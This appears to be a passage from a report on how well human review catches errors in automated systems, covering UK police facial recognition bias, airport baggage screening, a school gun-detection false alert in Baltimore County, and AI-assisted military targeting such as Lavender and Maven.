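The operators' check matters more for some people than for others. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm used by the Police National Database on a test database of about 180,000 photographs. In 3,914 searches, the person in the picture was not in the test database, so any face the software returned was wrong.

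At a match threshold of 0.8, the software returned a wrong face in 0.04% of these searches when the person in the picture was white, 4.0% when they were Asian and 5.5% when they were Black. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At a threshold of 0.9, it returned no wrong faces, but it found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with 99.0% at 0.8.

A wrong match harms somebody in the database, not the unknown person in the picture, though the two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory also worked out whose photographs would come up if the pictures police searched with followed the pattern of recent arrests. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7.

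| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Asian men would therefore make up about one in four of the people the software wrongly put forward, although they account for one in fourteen arrests. The test used good photographs, equal numbers from each group and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one, so these shares indicate the direction of the disparity more reliably than its size.

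The threshold the police use is not public either. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. But the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the algorithm did this only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, which suggests that the police use a threshold in the range where the unequal error rates appear.

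Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the chiefs' council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained about getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The inspectorate's figure of 74% for the year to March 2026 suggests that the higher threshold has not been restored, although the two figures may not cover quite the same searches.

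The forces' complaint had some merit. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only seven correct matches in a hundred in the laboratory, but blurred CCTV pictures tend to get lower scores, so the loss in real investigations was probably larger. Some of the missing leads would have pointed to the right burglar or rapist. But the police had no measurement of how many pointed to the wrong person, or how many of those the operators would have caught.

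### The police case for relying on operators

When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it said the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias. A trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match, as they did before anyone measured the bias. The police also reissued their guidance to remind operators of these checks.

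This argument has some merit. A wrong face on a list does no harm if the operator rejects it, and the laboratory's figures describe only the software. But because the laboratory explicitly left out whether operators correct the bias, its test doesn't support the police's confidence either.

Even good human review could leave the inequality in place. Suppose operators reject 80% of wrong matches, whatever the person's ethnicity. At the 0.8 threshold, the share of searches that end in a wrong match would fall from 5.5% to 1.1% for Black people and from 0.04% to 0.008% for white people. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the rate for Black people would still be more than 100 times as high. To remove the difference, operators would have to be much better at rejecting wrong matches between Black faces than between white ones. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people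 are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, so operators in a mostly white police force are more likely to be worse with Black faces.

Police oversight bodies learned of the problem late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but put this down to luck. Police arrested Choudhury about a month later.

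### Live cameras in London

With live facial recognition, the same stages take minutes or seconds. A wrongly matched person can quickly expose the mistake by showing documents, but only after the police have stopped them. Shaun Thompson says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity.

The most detailed outside account of this process dates from 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, then both at the University of Essex, observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials between June 2018 and February 2019. They analysed 42 alerts. Operators judged 16 not credible and 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been wrongly identified.

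If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, the operators caught slightly more than half of the 30 known false alerts. Even so, most of the people officers stopped were not on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray also described a presumption in favour of intervening, so officers tended to act on an alert unless the human check gave them a reason not to.

Newspapers and the Metropolitan Police disagreed over how to calculate the error rate. Only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were correct beyond doubt, so newspapers reported an error rate of 81%. The police divided the false alerts by all the faces the cameras had scanned and got a rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations are legitimate, but only the first helps an officer judge how far to trust an alert.

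By either measure, the technology has improved greatly. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the force tested cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. Staff monitored the cameras remotely while officers waited nearby. More than 470,000 people walked past, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force reported one false alert. If every arrest followed a correct alert, fewer than 1% of alerts were wrong.

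Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* objects that outsiders could not check the claim of one false alert, because the force had published it in a press release without the full evaluation. In reply to a freedom of information request, the force said that its annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the project. The claim is plausible because it fits the very low false alert rate the force has reported for a whole year, but it depends on how the force decides that an alert was false and how it treats alerts where officers never reached the person.

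If the claim is right, the operators' job has changed since 2019, when they had to reject most of the alerts they saw. In Croydon, an operator who watched every session for six months would have seen one false alert and had hardly any chance to practise on real mistakes. The force plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

The number of arrests is a poor measure of how many alerts were correct. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 matches may all have been correct. A high number of arrests can show that the cameras found people the police wanted, but a low number doesn't necessarily mean the matches were wrong. The same page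 mentions a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area, which could have had many other causes.

A live system can also treat people unequally without raising false alerts. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its cameras after academics found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. The ICO disclosed the pause, and its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) covers its audits of the Essex and Leicestershire forces. If the system finds wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people, every alert may be correct, so the operator has no reason to reject any of them and never sees the white people the system missed.

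### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police have arrested several innocent people after facial recognition searches of stored images, and lawsuits have revealed what the human check involved. In two Detroit cases, it was a photo line-up.

The first case began with the theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police searched for a face from the shop's surveillance video and got back an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. They warned in their report that the result was only a lead. A Detroit detective then showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's, and she picked him out. She had seen the thief only in the same video. Police arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

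The contractor had compared the same video with the same photograph as the software and the analyst before her, so her choice was not a separate piece of evidence, though it looked like one. Williams had an alibi that nobody had asked about. Around the time of the theft, he had posted a video of himself driving home from work.

In Porcha Woodruff's case, by contrast, the witness was the victim. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Woodruff for a robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The software had matched a woman in petrol station footage with a photograph from Woodruff's 2015 arrest. The victim then picked that photograph from a line-up, although the police could have used Woodruff's more recent driving licence picture. Woodruff spent about 11 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the charges a month later.

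Unlike the contractor, the victim had seen the offender in person. But even an honest witness may pick a lookalike found by the software, as some students did in the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, and nothing in the line-up corrected for this. Asking whether the robber had been visibly pregnant would have been a much better test.

In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams and accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or solely because a witness picked the person from a line-up that followed directly from such a result. Before holding such a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The police also had to audit cases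 since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

These rules are stricter than a general demand for human review because they specify which kind of second check does not count. On this point, they are also stricter than Washington State's ban on using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Under these rules, the detective in Williams's case would have needed evidence such as phone records or an eyewitness from the shop before showing anyone Williams's picture.

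These rules work only if officers follow them. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. Detroit's rules have more force than an internal policy because the court settlement lets someone outside the police demand compliance.

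### What the known cases say about frequency

The Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States by then. Ordinary detective work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, could have ruled out most of those arrested. These cases show how review can fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

Some failures never become known. A suspect may not learn that facial recognition played a part, and an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain will appear in the records as a success. People whom police question and release have less reason to sue. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that British police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects without finding out why.

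The cases that become known are also unusual. Lawyers and journalists prefer cases with glaring mistakes, and operators who correctly reject the suggested faces don't make the news, so the checks look worse than they are in an average investigation.

One can infer little from the British numbers about how often searches lead to wrongful arrests. If 74% of 291,341 searches returned a possible match, about 216,000 did so in a year. One wrongful arrest per 10,000 of those searches would mean about 22 innocent people arrested each year, and one per 100,000 would mean about two. A single well-known case like Choudhury's is compatible with either rate. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but that count depended on forces noticing and reporting their own mistakes.

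A better estimate would come from an independent body drawing a random sample of several thousand searches and following each one to its outcome. It could then count the wrong matches that operators confirmed, the ones that investigators acted on and the arrests that followed. These counts would also show at which stage the errors got through.

### The planned British law

Britain has no single law on police facial recognition, and the inspectors found that this makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need. The government consulted on such a law between December 2025 and February 2026. In its response on 4 November, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promised a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies, with a new independent oversight body.

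According to the Home Office's announcement of the same day, the law will require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people may be in the area. Independent testers will have to examine the technology for bias by age, sex and race. The new body will help write a binding code of practice and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

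None of this is law yet. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plans on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He had seen forces run live deployments in different ways. He asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice, which rules would be in the law and which in the code, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

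The government also has a replacement for the Cognitec algorithm, which it describes as highly accurate and free of bias. In December 2025 it expected to start operational tests early in 2026, and it now says that forces can introduce the new algorithm from 2027. Under Home Office plans for the new service, a trained operator will still decide on each match before an investigating officer takes over.

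A fairer algorithm would do more for people like Choudhury than another reminder to operators, because fewer wrong faces would reach the operators. But the announced tests cover only the technology. The announcement doesn't require tests of whether operators reject the wrong faces that remain, or whether investigators look for other evidence. Parliament could still add that requirement. The new body would need it, along with much better records than the ICO's auditors found, to prove that a force's human review was failing.

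## Screening for rare threats: baggage X-rays and weapon alarms

The operators who watched the Croydon cameras would have seen one false alert in six months. Airport baggage screeners have a similar problem, because they look for guns and bombs among bags that are nearly all harmless. Psychologists have studied this job for two decades, and their research provides some of the best evidence on how well people notice things that very rarely appear.

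### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

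A searcher has to decide how long to look and how much evidence to require before calling something a threat. When threats are rare, people stop sooner, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. They also require more evidence, so a shape they would call a gun barrel if threats were common can pass as an umbrella handle. In moving displays, people seem to miss rare threats more often because they require more evidence, not because they stop early, according to *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. Telling a camera operator to look for longer may therefore do little good.

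*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the evidence people required before reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

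When guns are rare, a screener who demands more evidence before stopping a bag makes fewer mistakes overall but misses more guns, and a missed gun matters far more than an unnecessary search. Suppose a screener misses 7% of guns and wrongly stops 10% of harmless bags. If they start demanding enough evidence that they miss 30% of guns, then under the standard statistical model they would wrongly stop only about 1.3% of harmless bags. In 1,000 bags with ten guns, their total errors would fall from about 100 to 16, but the average number of missed guns would rise from 0.7 to 3.

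Experience does not seem to protect people from this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and Godwin (2009) found the effect in working airport screeners. Radiologists show it too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to the routine work of a breast screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine work than in a later session that contained all 100 cases.

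How often each kind of threat appears also affects how likely people are to spot it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A screener who reliably finds common threats such as pocket knives may therefore still miss a rare one such as a bomb.

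### How airports keep screeners alert

A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides within seconds whether the bag might contain a prohibited item. If so, staff typically test the bag for traces of explosives and search it by hand, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains.

Before they start work, screeners must be certified under EU aviation security rules, which requires passing a standardised test in reading X-ray images. They must then be recertified at least every three years. This is much closer to a pass mark for reviewers than anything in the AI Act.

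Screeners also work in short spells. EU rules normally allow 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. American screeners had a 30-minute limit when Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) examined it, but the origin of this figure was unclear. The researchers proposed experiments to test whether 30 minutes was the best length and whether some officers could work for longer.

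During screeners' shifts, many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who raises the alarm gets a message that the threat was fictional, and one who does not react in time gets a message that they missed it. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a message also appears when a screener raises the alarm on a bag without an inserted threat. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real work hardly ever provides, and airports can measure how many inserted threats each screener finds.

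Some experimental evidence suggests that seeing frequent targets helps people find rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairs of searchers and forced slower answers. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. In a later test, newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. They found a larger share of the threats in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

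Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people who get feedback after every image demand even more evidence before reporting a target, probably because they are repeatedly told they were right to find nothing. Threat image projection largely avoids this because it shows no message when a screener correctly clears an ordinary bag.

The benefit is also narrow. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that inserted targets with feedback helped people mainly with the kind of target inserted. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* reports that volunteers got better at spotting knives, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size. An airport therefore needs a large and varied library of fictional threats. Inserted cases may add little where two people already examine every image.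 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over double screening.

Measuring an individual screener's detection rate this way takes many inserted threats. A screener who finds 80% of them in the long run could easily score from 65% to 95% on a set of 20, but would usually score between 74% and 86% on a set of 200. The airport also has to count false alarms.

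### When software marks the bag

Newer scanners can mark areas that may contain explosives, and airports were testing software to detect guns and knives when *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* appeared in 2019. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), Hättenschwiler and colleagues tested automated explosives detection with screeners at two airports. Screeners with less than a year in the job found many more explosives with its help. Experienced screeners already found most complete bombs, so they improved only on explosive material without a detonator or wiring. Detection was best when the machine's alarm sent the bag for a search and the screener could not dismiss it, although this slightly increased false alarms.

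A larger data set suggests why. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of inspectors and a detection program on 33,819 X-ray images, with an expert judging which was right. The table shows four possible rules worked out from those counts.

| Which items the checkpoint stops | Prohibited items missed (of 8,627) | Harmless items stopped (of 25,192) |
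|---|---|---|
| Those the inspector rejects | 840 (9.7%) | 1,224 (4.9%) |
| Those the software rejects | 339 (3.9%) | 4,952 (19.7%) |
| Those that both reject | 1,179 (13.7%) | 479 (1.9%) |
| Those that either rejects | 0 | 5,697 (22.6%) |

The zero is unrealistically low, because the data have no category for items that both the inspector and the software missed. The other figures still show how much the rule matters. If people see only what the software has flagged, an item is stopped only when both agree. This produces the fewest false alarms but misses the most threats.

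When software misses an item, it can also lead the inspector to miss it. In these data, inspectors caught 339 prohibited items that the software had cleared. An inspector whose automation bias led them to look only at marked areas would have missed them all. Marks therefore help most when the inspector still searches the rest of the image.

About a quarter of these images contained something prohibited, a far higher share than at an airport. If one bag in 10,000 held a bomb, software with the same false alarm rate would stop nearly 2,000 harmless bags for each bomb.

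### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Schools now use similar software on security cameras. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells a program that searches video for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County, Maryland, has connected it to thousands of school cameras.

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. According to the students' lawsuit, as Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, summarises it, eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), with details from Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

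| Time | What happened | The human check |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The school district received the alert, which Omnilert's monitoring staff had reviewed and forwarded | The company's reviewers let a false alert through |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative looked at the images and cancelled the alert | It worked, within two minutes |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer | Someone outside the review restarted the alarm |
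| Soon after | The officer called the local precinct because school hours were over | Nobody stopped the report because of the cancellation |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived to look for a "suspicious person with a weapon" | The responding officers had not seen the cancellation |

The people responsible for the check therefore got it right, but the organisation lost track of their answer. The district says it sends alerts to principals only for awareness. But the principal received a picture of what looked like an armed student, and could hardly be expected to do nothing.

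Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the case. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators.

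Training is the weakest of these remedies because it relies on a frightened person remembering the procedure. The investigators also could not confirm who had attended the original training, because the district provided no attendance logs. It would be safer if cancelling an alert replaced the picture in every copy of it, and if police dispatchers had to check the alert's status with the district's safety office before sending anyone.

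The alert also conveyed far more certainty than was justified. The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. But Matthews reports that monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required such a call. Not all the others were errors, since some were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

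Allen is black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects and does not consider race. This reasoning is inadequate because a program can ignore race and still make more mistakes with dark skin or in certain light. Only a comparison of its error rates could rule this out. That comparison would not answer the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

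As Eberhart (2026) reports in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, the four students sued Omnilert, the school district, the county and several officials on 17 November 2026. Omnilert says its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. The company faces another suit over a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville, where its software allegedly failed to detect the gun, in which case reviewers would have had no alert to check. No court has established either set of allegations.

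Baltimore County's reviewers may eventually make the opposite mistake and cancel an alert for a real gun. They cancel nearly every alert they see, and people in that situation start to demand too much evidence.

### What other reviewers could borrow

Some airport methods are inexpensive. A hospital or police force can test reviewers on images before appointing them, limit their time at the screen, and count missed threats separately from false alarms. Limiting screen time requires a colleague who can take over, which may be difficult for a school district with a handful of safety staff.

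Threat image projection is harder to copy elsewhere. American airports employ about 50,000 screeners, according to *ScreenADAPT*, so the government can spread the cost of an image library and training software across them. Screeners also see a constant stream of similar images, and a machine can insert a convincing threat into these. A benefits office would have to invent whole applications with plausible documents and keep them from triggering real payments.

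Showing screeners a fictional gun in a bag is also harmless, because a message tells them it is fictional before anyone searches the passenger. But a school alert about a fictional gunman could bring armed police if one of its 15 recipients failed to see that it was a test. Baltimore County would first have to make sure that a cancelled alert stays cancelled, and then send such tests only to the officials who validate alerts.

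Airports also benefit from a check that software cannot provide, in which a colleague opens the bag when a screener is unsure. A false alarm usually delays the passenger by a few minutes, so screeners can raise many. At Kenwood High School, a group of officers carried out the second check with their guns drawn. A school that wants its reviewers to report doubtful cases needs a gentler way to resolve them, such as looking at the live camera or asking a staff member who can see the student.

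## Human approval of AI-assisted military targeting

Soldiers have to catch targeting errors before a strike, because nobody can correct the mistake once a missile has hit. They often work with incomplete information and against an enemy who is trying to mislead them. An airport screener who has doubts about a bag can ask a colleague to open it, but soldiers who have doubts about a building can only sometimes send a drone for another look.

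### Where a person's judgement enters

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The table shows these steps for a building that an intelligence database lists as a barracks.

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Search satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages | Whether the sources are reliable and recent |
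| Identify the target | Label the building or match it with older records | Whether it is still a barracks |
| Check the target | Estimate the blast area and who may be inside | Whether an attack would be lawful, given the likely harm to civilians |
| Approve the strike | Rank targets and suggest a weapon | Whether to attack at all |
| Carry it out | Guide the weapon | Whether anything has changed, such as a bus arriving |

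The commander who approves a strike has to rely on the earlier steps. If a barracks became a clinic two years ago and nobody updated the database, the commander's file may still look complete and consistent. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on how to identify and approve targets, which warns that carelessness at this stage can have strategic consequences.

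People also make these mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sensor feeds might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

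### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

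The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Special approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or a specific group | Not required |
| Autonomous, with an operator supervising | The weapon, but the operator can stop it | Not required for some defensive uses against objects, such as intercepting incoming missiles |
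| Autonomous, with no operator supervising | The weapon | Required before development and again before use, except for some non-lethal uses against objects |

A semi-autonomous weapon roughly corresponds to human approval before action, and a supervised autonomous weapon to human monitoring with the power to intervene. The boundary can be hard to apply. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those targets.

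The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, although a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have been describing what the military does in practice. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a government symposium that year that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

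The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained in what the system can do and how to use it lawfully. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to deceive it. For weapons that need special approval, senior officials must verify before use that the training and controls have been shown to allow appropriate judgement. This check goes further than certifying attendance, but the directive sets no minimum share of wrong targets that operators must catch.

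The directive's largest gap for AI-assisted targeting is that it covers only weapon systems. It applies to software built into a weapon that suggests targets to the operator, but it may not cover a separate program that produces a list of targets for an officer to pass to an ordinary bomber. The law of war still governs the attack in that case. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat such a software kill chain as a weapon system. This seems right, because a mistake in the list can kill as many people as a mistake in the bomb's guidance. The gap is also becoming more important. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows AI a greater role in designating targets.

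On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, had questioned whether the deadline left enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

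### Lavender: twenty seconds for each target

The best-known account of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the army used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

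One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the investigation, the main check before a bombing was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The officers said the army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then allowed staff to use the list without examining the underlying intelligence.

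If the sample was representative, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The officers described checking that a target was male. That would have caught very few of the errors, because Lavender reportedly confused militants with police officers, civil defence workers, relatives and people with the same name, many of whom are men. Checking 60 targets for 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes, so a longer working day would not necessarily have helped. Officers needed to check whether each target was a militant, and they needed the evidence to do so.

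The army rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in full. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

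Both accounts of the time spent per target could be true, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. But the accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender identified militants. The officers were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process, while the army has an interest in denying their claims. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, could help resolve the disagreement, but the army has not released any.

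### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

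A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how long staff reviewed each target. Many teams can work at once, and staff may have prepared some targets months earlier. Calculating the time per target requires the number of reviewers and the hours they worked, as in the staffing calculation for a benefits office.

What is known about the cause of the Minab strike comes from three parties.

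- **The press.** Reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, warnings that went unheeded and too much reliance on AI.
- **Palantir.** The company says that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
- **The Pentagon.** It had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

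Palantir's statement does not necessarily conflict with the press reports. Software can process an old record exactly as designed and still put a school on a target list. Staff can also rely too much on software that works properly. If the reports are right, a reviewer would have needed enough authority to stop the strike and either a recent picture of the site or a colleague's warning, because checking the same record again would not have helped.

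Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). A supplier unable to find this out also cannot tell whether the human decided carefully.

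In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports on a congressional hearing in September where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. They argued that people have less time to intervene because AI now helps to identify and recommend targets.

### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI states in its published principles for national security partnerships that human judgement over critical decisions must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". The company acknowledges that reviewers may defer to the system, have too little time to assess its outputs, or be unable to understand what it is doing. It promises to consider both whether a human is nominally in the loop and whether the system allows real judgement at the moment of decision.

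OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, but it does not require a human decision on every action the system takes. It therefore does not rule out targeting, but systems that automate substantial parts of it get closer scrutiny.

A stricter view is that a person should assess each target. The difference matters for weapons such as the drones described in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). About two years ago, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. People had chosen the area, and AI picked the targets within it. The table applies both standards to this attack and two other cases. OpenAI's principles do not govern any of them, so the last column is only illustrative.

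| Case | Did a person assess each target? | Would it meet OpenAI's standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as the officers described it | Formally, for about 20 seconds | Probably not, because the judgement was not meaningful in practice |
| The drones near Bakhmut | No | Possibly, if people knew enough about who was in the area and set suitable limits |
| A ship's automatic defence against missiles | Not necessarily | Probably, if the crew set the limits and can switch it off |

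Compliance is easier to check when a person must assess each target, because an inspector can ask who approved a particular strike. That person also has a chance to notice a surrendering soldier or a child. But as the Lavender case suggests, an army can formally comply while barely reviewing its targets. OpenAI's standard rules out that kind of token approval, but the standard depends on how well people can predict what the weapon will encounter. Such prediction is feasible when the targets are missiles approaching a ship at sea. In a town, civilians can walk into the area after the commander has approved it, so someone should assess each target there.

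OpenAI also leaves "appropriate" judgement undefined, and expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into a kind of case law. It says it will not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can oversee them, and lists audit logs and contractual limits among its safeguards. OpenAI may be able to see little of sensitive military work itself, so oversight will depend heavily on what the government's overseers are allowed to see.

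### Can faster review protect civilians?

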